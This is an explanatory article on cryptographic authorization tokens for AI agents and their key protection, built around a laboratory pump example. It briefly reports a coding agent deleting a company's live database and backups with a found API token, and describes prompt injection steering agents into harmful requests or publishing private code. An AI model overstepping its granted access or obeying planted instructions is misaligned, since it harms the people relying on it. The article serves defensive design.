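# Cryptographic Authorization Tokens for Autonomous Systems and the Protection of Their Keys

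## What an authorization token is and what it must withstand

An authorization token is a short authenticated message that lets an automated system carry out one bounded action, such as a payment up to a certain sum, one movement of a valve, or a block of computation. The message specifies the permitted action, the equipment and the limits. It comes with a cryptographic value that no longer matches if any part of the message is changed. Such tokens are useful when one machine decides on an action and another carries it out, and the second machine has little reason to trust whatever carried the message between them. AI agents fit this description well, because a language model chooses the next step and calls outside tools to take it.

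### One request, from agent to motor

Suppose an AI agent running experiments in a laboratory needs a reagent from a motor-driven pump. It asks to dispense up to 40 mL by sending a request to an issuer, the component that decides whether to permit an action. The issuer checks the request against the laboratory's policy, including whether the experiment uses this reagent and how much the agent has already had that day. If the policy allows the request, the issuer writes a message *m* that names the agent, the pump, the reagent, the 40 mL limit and an expiry time. It then uses a key *K* to compute an authenticating value over *m*, and sends both to the agent as a token. The agent passes the token to the pump's controller, which contains the verifier, the component that checks tokens. The verifier checks that the value matches *m*, that *m* names this pump, and that the token has not expired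 or been used before. The controller powers the motor only if all these checks pass, and it cuts the power at 40 mL.

The agent carries the token but never has *K*. It could lose the token or present it at the wrong pump, but if it changed 40 to 400, the authenticating value would no longer match. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing and controlling agents' actions, uses the same division. The language model only proposes actions, and the executor accepts a side effect only with a token from a separate runtime. Each token includes a hash of the exact action, an expiry, a ceiling on cost and a hash of the data behind the decision. The data hash prevents anyone from redeeming the token, even for the original action, once those data have changed.

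A token cannot contain everything a verifier needs. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for language-model agents, the issuer signs thirteen fields, including the agent, the action, the resource, the expiry and the number of calls allowed, and a verifier can authenticate them without contacting the issuer. The gateway that enforces the token must still look up whether anyone has revoked it and how much of its budget remains. Similarly, *m* can set the pump's ceiling, but the controller must record in its own memory that 25 mL has already left the bottle, and an attacker who can reset that memory can exceed the ceiling without breaking the cryptography.

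### Authentication, authorization and execution

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to something. People still confuse the two. The pump's issuer may be certain that a request came from the laboratory's own agent and still have no reason to release this reagent for this experiment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies the distinction to language models. A model's decision to call a tool does not authorize the call, so something other than the model has to permit it.

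In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) call for cryptographic evidence that a specific request satisfies the policy in its context. They argue that existing mechanisms establish identity and delegate authority without providing this evidence. The pump's token does not provide it either. It proves that something with access to *K* approved 40 mL, but the verifier must trust that the issuer applied the laboratory's policy correctly.

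Execution is the physical event, in which the motor turns and liquid moves. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a conceptual preprint from a security company, divide the process into five stages: someone proposes a request, someone authorizes it, a command goes out, the command reaches a boundary that can accept or refuse it, and the physical change occurs or does not. Authorization and execution can each occur without the other. The issuer may approve 40 mL, but the controller may refuse the command because the token has expired. Liquid may also flow without a token because a maintenance program drives the motor directly. Wu and colleagues call this bypass execution and distinguish it from cases where the command passes through the boundary after someone has disabled or misconfigured the check. Both count as execution because the reagent reaches the beaker.

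### Hashes, MACs, signatures, nonces and counters

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly recover the input from that value or find two inputs with the same value. A hash function uses no key, so an attacker who alters *m* can compute a fresh hash of the altered message, and a hash alone is not evidence of who wrote the message. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early use of the one-way property, in which a system stores only a transformed version of each password so that a thief who reads the list cannot easily recover the passwords.

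A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value, called a tag, computed from a message and a secret key *K*. To check a tag, the verifier recomputes it with the same key and compares the result with the tag it received. Anything that can check a tag can therefore also make one, so a pump that stores *K* can approve its own requests. The most familiar construction, HMAC, uses a hash function.

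Digital signatures use separate keys for signing and checking. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one. An attacker who reads all the keys in a pump that checks signatures therefore still cannot forge one. *AgentCap* uses a signature scheme called Ed25519.

A nonce, written *n*, is a value that is used only once. The verifier usually picks it, sends it out, and accepts only a token that contains it. A token from an earlier action contains a different nonce, so the verifier rejects it. This requires an extra exchange of messages before every action.

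A monotonic counter, written *c*, is a stored number that can only go up. Each token carries a number, and the verifier refuses any token whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This method needs no prior exchange, but it depends on the storage, because if someone restores an earlier value, the verifier will accept old tokens again. Designers often combine counters with nonces. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes that secure hardware hold agents' keys, much as it holds the passkeys people use to log in. In that design, which Ganesan has not yet fully built, the receiving service checks that the nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the counter has risen. If the counter has not risen, somebody may have cloned the key, so the service revokes it.

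### Five attackers

The simplest attacker is on the network and can read and resend any message among the agent, issuer and pump. This attacker has copies of genuine tokens but no key, so they cannot forge a token if the MAC or signature is sound. They can still resend a genuine one, which is called a replay attack. The pump will then deliver a second 40 mL unless a nonce, counter or expiry causes it to reject the copy. An attacker who can also hold messages back can keep the pump idle indefinitely, and no token prevents that.

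A manipulated agent is a harder case because its requests come from a legitimate source. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them. The attacker gains the agent's standing to make requests and any unused tokens it holds. The attacker cannot make tokens, but can obtain any that the issuer would grant in response to a plausible lie. Surapani and colleagues therefore assume that language models are unreliable rather than malicious, and treat their output as an input to the authorization decision. A token then limits the damage to what the issuer was willing to approve, which may still include a harmful action such as dispensing 40 mL of the wrong reagent.

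An attacker who compromises the issuing software can approve any request. If *K* is in the software's memory, the attacker can copy it and keep making tokens elsewhere after the laboratory has repaired the issuer. If separate hardware holds *K*, the attacker cannot copy it but can still use the hardware to authenticate messages. Published designs for agents tend to assume that the issuer is not compromised. Ganesan excludes a compromised identity provider, which has authority over policy in that design, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists the credential issuer among its trusted components. That is a generous assumption about software that continually decides on requests from a possibly hostile agent.

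The pump's computer may run other software beside the verifier, such as a logging program or a web page for technicians. An attacker who takes over such a program may be able to read a MAC key from an ordinary file, restore an old counter value, or send commands straight to the motor without a token, depending on how well the computer separates its programs. Ganesan's threat model includes malicious code with the same privileges as the agent but excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges. On a small controller that runs every program with full privileges, the model would leave out the most likely case.

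Someone with physical access can open the case, probe the circuit, swap a memory chip for an older copy, or connect a battery to the motor. No token can prevent the last of these, because the motor then runs without going through the circuit that checks tokens. Ganesan excludes physical attacks on secure hardware, and Surapani and colleagues exclude hardware compromise except where it directly affects authorization. That is reasonable for a cloud service, but less so for a pump on a bench, where people can reach the hardware.

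One attacker can also hold several of these positions at once. Wu and colleagues group components into trust domains, within which a single compromise, administrator or update channel reaches every component. If the same technician's account can change the software of both the issuer and the pump, whoever steals that account controls both the decision and the check, so separating the two doesn't protect against that attacker.

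### Capabilities and complete mediation

The authorization token descends from the capability. According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, the term dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for the supervisor of a computer that many programs shared. Each computation ran with a list of capabilities and could access only the objects on that list. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified the operations that the computation could perform on it. Saltzer and Schroeder later defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that is accepted as proof that its presenter may access the object it names.

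In those machines, the supervisor prevented programs from forging tickets by not letting them write to the list. A token for the pump crosses a network and passes through the agent, where no supervisor protects it, so the MAC or signature has to protect against forgery instead.

An unforgeable token is of little use if people can bypass the check on it. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted to share computers among users with different security clearances and feared that one of them might be hostile. His panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference to a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel then judged Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, by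 these requirements. Much of it ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so some references went unchecked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation", which is still standard, for the requirement that every access be checked. They also warned that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it whenever the authority changes. For the pump, complete mediation has to cover the whole action as well as every route to the motor. A verifier that approves 40 mL and then lets the motor run unsupervised has checked only the start of the action. To enforce the ceiling, a trustworthy component has to measure the flow until the motor stops.

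Anderson stated that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment and protected communications. A token with a nonce or counter provides much of the protection for messages, but physical security remains a separate problem, as it was in 1972.

### Why an API key cannot hold an agent to a narrower limit

Most agents use an API key or a password instead of this kind of token. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service, and a password works in much the same way. Surapani and colleagues class static API keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who has the key can use it and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent's legitimate calls from calls made by compromised software or triggered by planted text.

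Suppose the pump accepted a key that permits dispensing, and the laboratory instructed its agent to take no more than 40 mL. A request for 400 mL would carry the same key as a request for 40 mL, and neither would record the instruction, so the pump could enforce only the key's general permission to dispense. The laboratory can write its limit into the agent's prompt or program, and an agent that works as intended will respect it. But Ganesan observes that content that subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards inside the same process. Those safeguards also don't constrain a thief who copies the key and uses it elsewhere.

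Parkinson and colleagues give a real example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where programmers store their code in repositories, with a common type of access token that covers all of a user's repositories. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues of one repository. Such excess access can cause harm. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the founder of PocketOS, which serves rental businesses, said a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups after finding an API token in an unrelated file. He also said the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*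 (2026).

One solution is to issue narrower keys, which works when the task is known in advance. Parkinson and colleagues agree that a read-only token for one repository would have stopped a reported attack in which planted text steered an agent into publishing private code. They object that the agent's next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to write. Another solution is a proxy that holds the key and rejects any request for a volume above 40 mL. This also works, because the agent no longer holds the key, but the proxy is now both issuer and verifier, and the key it holds still permits everything.

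Organisations give agents broad credentials partly out of habit from managing people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they settled for permissions by role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text from which software can compute the permissions it needs. Adoption has been slow. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents find and call tools, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for building APIs.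 Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep such keys in unencrypted environment variables.

The capability tokens in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) are signed records of the agent, the resource and the limits on access. Agents present them as bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy as well as the agent can unless the service requires proof that the presenter is the agent named in the record. Even without that proof, a stolen token for the pump gives a thief at most 40 mL from one pump before the token expires, provided that the verifier accepts it only once, whereas a stolen API key gives the thief everything the key permits until someone notices and revokes it.

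## Authenticating a token and tying it to one exact action

The 40 mL limit on a stolen token holds only if the tag algorithm is sound and the issuer computes the tag over the right bytes.

### How HMAC computes a tag

The obvious way to make a tag, hashing the key *K* followed by the message *m*, is unsafe with SHA-256, a widely used hash function with a 32-byte output. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, updating an internal state after each one, and outputs the final state. An attacker who sees the tag H(K ‖ m), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end, can load that state and continue hashing without knowing *K*. This length-extension attack produces a correct tag for a longer message made up of *m*, some filler and whatever the attacker adds. If the pump read its requests as text and let a later entry override an earlier one, the attacker could append a second volume of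 400 mL.

HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti published in 1996, prevents the attack by hashing twice. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, define the tag T as:

T = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

K₀ is the key brought to the length of one block, so a 32-byte key gets 32 zero bytes on the end. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The two pads are fixed and public. The inner pad, ipad, is the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, and the outer pad, opad, is 0x5C repeated 64 times. Combining K₀ with each pad by exclusive-or gives two blocks that differ in half their bits.

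The inner hash takes the first of these key blocks, then the message *m*, and produces a 32-byte digest. The outer hash takes the other key block, then that digest, and outputs the tag. An attacker on the network sees the tag but never the inner digest, so they have no state from which to extend *m*. They can extend the outer hash, but the result is not the tag of any message, because the verifier always gives the outer hash exactly one key block and one digest.

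The pump's message is 47 bytes long, so each hash processes two blocks, the first of which depends only on the key. The controller can process these first blocks once, store the resulting states and halve the work for every later token. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require the controller to keep the stored states secret, since anyone who has both can compute tags without the key.

They also require a key of at least 128 bits and advise against keys longer than a block, which HMAC hashes to a shorter value before use. Because HMAC pads short keys with zeros, a short key and the same key with a zero byte added at the end give identical tags. The laboratory avoids this by generating every key at random and at the same length.

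The draft will replace FIPS 198-1, the existing federal standard for HMAC. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025) gives editorial reasons for the change, such as adding block sizes for the newer SHA-3 hash functions, and mentions no weakness in HMAC.

### What unforgeability promises

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC by a game. The attacker may ask for the tags of as many messages as they like and may choose each message after seeing the earlier tags. They win if they then produce a valid tag for any new message, even a meaningless one. A MAC is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

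This gives the attacker a lot of power, but it is realistic for the pump, because a manipulated agent can send the issuer thousands of requests and collect a tag for each one the issuer approves. Unforgeability means that having the tags for every volume from 1 to 40 mL doesn't help the agent compute the tag for 400 mL.

A mathematical proof supports the security of HMAC with SHA-256, but it assumes that the function SHA-256 applies to each block behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. Under that assumption, forging a tag by a general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ computations of that function, which is far out of reach. Nobody has proved the assumption, although years of attempts to break SHA-256 have not refuted it.

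Unforgeability covers only new messages, so it does not prevent replays or harmful requests that the issuer approves. A tag also cannot prove to an outsider who created it, because both the issuer and the pump can compute it. If the laboratory and the pump's manufacturer disagree about who approved 40 mL, the tag cannot settle the dispute.

### AES-CMAC

CMAC builds its tag from a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles blocks of a fixed size. The cipher is usually AES, which uses 16-byte blocks. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005) suggests CMAC for systems where a cipher is more readily available than a hash function, such as a small controller with an AES circuit. CMAC enciphers the message block by block, mixing each result into the next block. It also mixes a secret derived from the key into the last block. An older method, CBC-MAC, lacked this secret,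 which let attackers forge tags when messages varied in length. The pump's 47 bytes need three AES operations and give a tag of up to 16 bytes, half the length of HMAC's. Either algorithm would suit the pump, and the example uses HMAC.

### The pump's token, field by field

| Field | Bytes | In the example | What an attacker gains if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | Format 1 | Can have the pump read the bytes by the rules of another format |
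| Device | 8 | This pump's number | Can use the token at any pump with the same key |
| Action code | 2 | Dispense from line 3 | Can turn the approval into another operation, or draw a different reagent |
| Volume limit | 4 | 40,000 microlitres | Can dispense any amount |
| Counter, *c* | 8 | One more than the last | Can reuse an old token if the pump ever repeats a nonce |
| Expiry | 4 | Two minutes from issue | Can hold back an unused token until it suits them |
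| Policy version | 4 | The current rules | Can use an approval that the issuer gave under withdrawn rules |
| Nonce, *n* | 16 | The pump's random value | Can collect tokens before the pump has asked for any |

These fields come to 47 bytes, and the tag adds 32:

m = version ‖ device ‖ action ‖ volume ‖ c ‖ expiry ‖ policy ‖ n

T = HMAC(K, m)

token = m ‖ T (79 bytes)

The action code identifies the reagent by its supply line, so the token needs no separate field for it. The layout also leaves out the agent's name to save space, so the pump will act for whoever presents the token. The laboratory relies on the issuer's log to find out which agent received it.

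The policy version lets the pump refuse unused tokens that were approved under old rules. For example, if the laboratory cuts the permitted volume to 10 mL after a safety notice, it raises the policy version and sends the new number to the pump, which then refuses every token with an older version.

The version byte affects safety. If format 2 measured volume in millilitres and the pump supported both formats, an attacker who could choose the format could turn 40,000 microlitres into 40 litres. The byte has to be inside *m*, where the tag covers it, because an attacker can change anything outside *m* without invalidating the tag.

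The issuer and pump must also use the same byte order for numbers. In hexadecimal, 40,000 is 00 00 9C 40 with the largest part first. A controller that read the smallest part first would interpret the same four bytes as about 1.08 billion microlitres, or 1,084 litres. The tag would still be correct, because both machines compute it from the same bytes.

### Two actions, one string of bytes

A designer might prefer text to fixed binary fields. Suppose the issuer writes the action code and the volume in millilitres as decimal numbers and joins them into one string before computing the tag. Code 12 dispenses harmless buffer solution and code 1 dispenses the reagent. The issuer approves 40 mL of buffer and computes the tag over "1240".

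The agent sends the pump the code, the volume and the tag as separate items, and the pump joins the first two to check the tag. An attacker changes the code to 1 and the volume to 240. The pump joins them, gets "1240" again, finds that the tag matches, and dispenses 240 mL of reagent. The encoding gave two actions the same string, so the attack succeeded even though HMAC worked correctly and nobody forged a tag for a new string.

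Fixed-width fields prevent this, because the action code always occupies bytes 10 and 11 of *m*. If fields must vary in length, the issuer can prefix each one with its length. The approved action then becomes "2:12,2:40" and the attacker's becomes "1:1,3:240". NIST has also specified TupleHash, a hash function for sequences of separate strings.

Formats such as JSON, which writes data as named text entries, can also represent one action in several ways. The order of the entries can change, and 40 can become 40.0. If the issuer and pump write the same request differently, the pump rejects a genuine token. A request that contains the volume twice is more dangerous, because one program may use the first value and another the last. The pump can avoid both problems by checking the tag over the bytes as they arrived, rejecting duplicates, and taking the volume only from the bytes it has checked.

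### Separate keys for separate purposes

Suppose the pump reports each finished job to the issuer in a 47-byte message that has the same layout as an approval and is authenticated with the same *K*. An attacker who records a report could send it back to the pump as an approval. The tag would be valid, although the pump might reject the message because of its counter or nonce.

It is safest to use one key for approvals and another for reports. Sönmez Turan and Brandão forbid any other use of a key that an application uses to authenticate messages with HMAC. The laboratory can derive both keys from one master key by computing one HMAC over "pump 17 approvals" and another over "pump 17 reports", as long as it uses the master key only to derive other keys.

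CMAC provides a less obvious reason for this rule. Some systems publish the encryption of a block of zeros so people can check that two devices hold the same key. CMAC derives its secret subkeys from that same value, so publishing it would let anyone compute them. Dworkin forbids publishing it and requires that a CMAC key be used only for CMAC.

When two kinds of message must share a key, a label at the start of the authenticated data can distinguish them. The sender doesn't need to transmit the label if both sides already know it. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), a car-industry standard usually known as SecOC, uses a 16-bit identifier for each kind of message. The sender and receiver both include it when they compute the tag, but the sender doesn't transmit it.

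### Comparing tags in constant time

The pump finishes its check by comparing the tag it computed with the tag it received. An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so a tag with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the next byte. They find a 32-byte tag in at most 8,192 tries, plus repeats to average out the noise, whereas blind guessing would take around 2²⁵⁵ tries.

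A constant-time comparison always examines all 32 bytes. The program computes the exclusive-or of each pair of bytes, combines the results, and checks only at the end whether any bit differed. Using a new nonce after every failure also hinders a timing attack, because the correct tag changes before the attacker can use what they learned.

### How long the tag must be

An attacker without *K* can also write a request for 400 mL and attach a guessed tag. They must send each guess to the pump, because they can't check it on their own computers. If the tag has *t* bits, the probability that one of *q* guesses will succeed is about q/2ᵗ.

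A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would find the right one in about 25 days on average and just under 50 days at most. If the pump locks after ten failures, the chance of a forgery falls to 10/2³², or about 2.3 in a billion. But then anyone who can send messages to the pump can shut it down with ten bad ones. The failure count also has to survive a restart, or the attacker can clear it by switching the pump off and on. With a 64-bit tag, the same attacker would need almost 300 million years on average, so the pump would not need the lockout.

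Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow designers to shorten an HMAC tag to 32 bits, but ask for a careful risk analysis below 64 bits. Anyone who shortens the tag must set a maximum number of failed checks and stop using the key when failures reach that limit. In their example, a designer uses 64-bit tags and accepts a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of forgery (about one in a trillion), which allows 2²⁴ failed checks (about 17 million). An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would almost certainly not forge a tag, but would reach the limit in less than five hours and force the laboratory to replace the key.

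Cars use much shorter tags. SecOC offers three standard profiles, all using AES-CMAC. Two keep 24 bits of the tag, and the third, for a car network called CAN, keeps 28. An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would guess a 24-bit tag in a few hours and a 28-bit tag in two or three days. SecOC often sends only part of the message's counter, or none of it, so a receiver may retest a failed message with the next possible counter value, and each retest gives a forged message another chance to pass.

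These tags are short because a classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data. The pump's 32-byte tag alone would fill four messages. The CAN profile sends 28 bits of tag and 4 bits of counter, which together take up half a message. AUTOSAR also wanted to protect existing vehicle systems with few extra resources. It acknowledges that NIST considers 64 bits sufficient against guessing, and leaves the decision to use shorter tags to a security expert.

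Other industries have made the same compromise. When NIST (2024) asked whether to require the 64-bit minimum it recommends for CMAC tags, Ericsson pointed out in *Comments on SP 800-38B “The CMAC Mode for Authentication” and SP 800-38C* (2024) that 32-bit tags are standard in most radio links, including 5G. A short tag is easier to justify where one forged message does little harm, for example because a genuine reading replaces it a moment later. The pump should keep the full tag, because a single forged token could make it release reagent that nobody can put back, and the laboratory's network has ample room for 79 bytes.

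### Hashing long parameters

Four bytes are enough for a volume, but an agent might ask the pump to run a programme with thousands of steps, each with its own flow rate and pause. The issuer can hash the whole programme and put the 32-byte result in *m*. The pump hashes the programme it receives and runs it only if the two hashes match. The token grows from 79 bytes to 111, however long the programme is.

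This hash should keep its full length even where the tag is short. An attacker can test guesses at a tag only by sending them to the pump, but can search for two programmes with the same hash on their own computers. If the issuer kept only 64 bits of the hash, a manipulated agent could find a harmless programme and a harmful one with the same hash after about 2³² attempts, which is easy for a modern computer. It could then submit the harmless programme for approval and give the pump the harmful one. With all 256 bits, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

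*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a hash in the Lab Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments. The protocol sorts operations into four safety classes. Routine, reversible operations need no special approval. An operation that is costly or hard to reverse needs either a fresh operator-confirmation token or a standing grant under the laboratory's policy. Hazardous operations, such as those involving lasers or high pressure, always need a token signed by a recognised safety authority.

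The operator-confirmation token names the task, the instrument, the operation and the approving authority. It also carries an issue time, an expiry, a value that makes it usable only once, and a SHA-256 hash of the task's parameters. Before hashing, the software sorts the parameter names and converts quantities to standard units, so 40 mL and 0.04 L give the same hash. It includes the instrument and operation in the hashed text so that no one can move the approval to another machine. A digital signature protects the whole token.

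An approval under the Lab Agent Protocol covers exact values, whereas the pump's token sets a maximum. An agent approved for 40 mL could dispense 35 mL under the pump's token but would need new approval under the protocol. Exact values give the human approver a definite action to judge, but they also lead to more requests, and Zhu and colleagues recognise that operators who face too many may stop reading them. The protocol requires the approval request to show the actual values and hazards as well as the hash, because nobody can judge a request from a 32-byte hash alone.

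A weakness of the design is that the laboratory declares the safety class of each operation. If it labels a hazardous operation as routine, the instrument does not require a token. Zhu and colleagues propose a shared minimum class for each type of instrument, which would make such mislabelling easier to detect. Nobody had implemented the protocol when they published it in June 2026, and they support its benefits with arguments rather than tests.

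### The request and its effects

A valid tag covers the request as the issuer recorded it, but running that request may have effects that the record omits. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft on coding agents, found that a token check limited to a request's recorded fields cannot detect effects further downstream. The pump has the same problem. Its token permits 40,000 microlitres from line 3, but the controller uses a calibration table to convert microlitres into turns of the motor. If someone halves the table's volume per turn, the motor turns twice as many times and the pump delivers 80 mL, while its own records show 40 mL.

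The issuer can narrow this gap by adding to *m* a hash of each file that affects the action. For the pump, these files would be the calibration table, the list of action codes and any programme of steps. If somebody changes one of them after approval, its hash no longer matches and the pump does not start.

If the pump hashes a programme on a shared disk and then reads it again to run it, an attacker can swap the file in between. The controller should first copy the programme into memory that other software cannot change, then hash that copy and run it. The Lab Agent Protocol fixes a request at an earlier stage. An agent may describe its goal in ordinary language, and the instrument's software replies with a proposal containing exact parameters. The agent accepts the proposal by its reference number, and the instrument must run it unchanged.

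Under freezing, even a harmless recalibration cancels every outstanding approval, so freezing works best when approvals are short-lived and the agent can easily request another.

It also works only for data. If a technician has put the wrong solvent in the bottle on line 3, the pump will dispense 40 mL of it under a valid token. A barcode reader can check the label on the bottle, but not the liquid inside. Zhu and colleagues address a related danger, in which two steps are safe separately but hazardous together, such as making a compound that reacts with air and then measuring it in the open. Their protocol attaches the information an instrument has about a sample to its signed result, and the next instrument must check that information before anyone loads the sample. This helps only if that information includes the compound's sensitivity to air.

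## Preventing reuse with counters, nonces and clocks

A token for 40 mL is still genuine when the pump receives it a second time. To refuse a copy, the pump must compare the token with something that changes between actions, either a stored number, a random challenge or the time. The token has a field for each because the three methods fail in different circumstances.

### Counters and acceptance windows

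The issuer numbers the tokens it makes for each pump. The pump stores the number of the last token it accepted, which takes 8 bytes, and accepts a new token only if its number *c* is higher. If the stored number is 811, the pump accepts token 812 and stores 812, so it rejects any copy of that token. The pump needs no clock. The issuer can make tokens 812 to 820 in the morning, and the agent can present them in order throughout the day while the network is down.

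If token 813 is lost in transit, the pump still accepts 814, because the rule requires only a higher number, not the next one in sequence. Reordering causes more trouble. If two agents hold 813 and 814 and 814 arrives first, the pump refuses 813 even though nobody has used it.

An acceptance window lets the pump accept tokens that arrive out of order. The pump stores the highest number it has accepted and one bit for each of the 64 numbers below it, which records whether it has accepted that number. When 813 arrives after 814, its bit is still clear, so the pump accepts it and sets the bit. The pump then rejects any copy of 813, as well as any token numbered below the window. However, an unused token now stays valid until the pump accepts a number more than 64 above it, which gives a thief longer to use it.

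Whichever rule the pump follows, it must check the tag before it changes the stored number. Otherwise an attacker without the key could send a token with the largest possible number and an invalid tag, and the pump would reject every genuine token afterwards.

### Resynchronization in HOTP and car keys

In some systems, the message is too short to include the counter. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) defines a one-time login password that a key-ring device or smart card can generate. The device computes an HMAC over its counter with a key it shares with the server, then shortens the result to at least six digits. The user types only those digits, so the server has to work out which counter value produced them.

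The two counters drift apart because the device's counter rises whenever someone asks for a code, while the server's rises only after a successful login. Suppose both are at 100 and the user generates three codes without using them, so the next code comes from 103. The server computes the codes for *s* consecutive values, starting with its own counter's. If *s* is 5, it tries 100 to 104, finds the match at 103 and moves its counter to 104, so the three unused codes no longer work. If the user had left five codes unused, the next would have come from 105, and the server would have found no match.

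A wider window makes guessing easier, because each guess can match any of the *s* codes in the window. M'Raihi and colleagues put an attacker's chance of success in *v* attempts at about sv/10ᵈ for codes of *d* digits. With six digits, ten attempts and a window of 5, that is 1 in 20,000. A window of 100 raises it to 1 in 1,000. They recommend the smallest window that users can tolerate, and suggest that a server may ask for two or three consecutive codes before it resynchronizes, since a run of codes is much harder to guess than one.

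HOTP also has an optional extension in which the device sends its counter openly. According to the text quoted in Li's (2020) unsuccessful correction request in *RFC Errata*, the server checks that the device's counter is no lower than its own and at most *s* higher, then computes a single code. The window therefore no longer improves an attacker's chance of guessing a valid code. The pump's token works the same way, and an upper limit on jumps is useful there too. Without one, if a faulty issuer once made a valid token with the largest 8-byte number, the pump would accept it and could never accept another.

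Remote car keys use a similar method called a rolling code. People press the buttons by accident, so the car accepts codes somewhat ahead of its own counter and has a further rule for resynchronizing a key that has drifted too far. In 2022 Csikor and colleagues published RollBack, an attack that used this rule on some cars to move the counter backwards, so that codes the car had already accepted worked again. The attack did not break the cipher or extract a key. HOTP avoids this weakness because its server only searches forwards. Car makers can fix the weakness by never letting resynchronization lower the counter, or by having the car send a fresh challenge to a key that can reply.

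### Nonces chosen by the pump

When the agent asks for a challenge, the pump generates a 16-byte nonce, keeps a copy in working memory and sends the nonce to the agent, which includes it in its request to the issuer. The pump erases its copy once it has accepted a token with that nonce. The challenge request and the pump's reply add two messages to each action compared with using a counter.

The nonce does not have to survive a power cut, because losing it only makes the token issued for it useless. But the agent cannot collect tokens in advance, because the issuer has to reply after the pump has chosen the nonce. The pump can stay off the network as long as the agent can reach both the pump and the issuer.

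This method fails if a nonce repeats, because a token recorded for the earlier exchange then fits the later one. If the pump draws *q* random values from *N* possibilities, the probability that at least two of them match is approximately:

p ≈ 1 − e^(−q²/2N)

For 2³² values of 64 bits, q² equals *N*, so the exponent is −1/2 and the probability is about 39%. For the same number of 128-bit values, the size that the 16-byte field holds, the probability is about 2⁻⁶⁵, or 3 in 10²⁰, so a repeat is implausible. The pump would never dispense four billion doses, but an attacker can request challenges without presenting any tokens, and at 1,000 a second would collect 2³² of them in 50 days. To exploit a repeat, the attacker would also need a recorded token for the repeated value.

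A long nonce does not help if the random generator is poor. A small controller whose generator starts in the same state every time the power comes on will repeat the same series of nonces. The counter in the pump's token protects against this.

An attacker can also use the challenges to keep the pump idle. If the pump holds only one nonce at a time, anyone who requests a new one cancels the token that an honest agent is waiting for. The attack is harder if the pump holds several nonces, each for a couple of minutes, but a persistent attacker can still use up all the slots.

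### Expiry times

The pump needs a clock to enforce an expiry time, but it doesn't need to keep a record of past tokens or exchange extra messages. It can work offline for as long as its clock is accurate.

Until it expires, however, a token can be used any number of times. Suppose the pump delivers 2 mL a second, so 40 mL takes 20 seconds. If the pump checked only the tag and a two-minute expiry, one token could run it six times and release 240 mL. Expiry limits how long a lost or stolen token remains dangerous, but the pump needs a separate check to prevent reuse during that time.

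Clock errors change that limit. If the pump's clock is ten minutes slow, a two-minute token lasts for twelve. If it is three minutes fast, the pump treats every such token as expired on arrival. A controller with a flat clock battery may start up with its clock set to the factory date, when none of the issuer's tokens has yet expired. To prevent this, the pump can store the latest time it has seen and refuse to start its clock from an earlier time. The stored time is then a monotonic counter and needs the same protection as any other.

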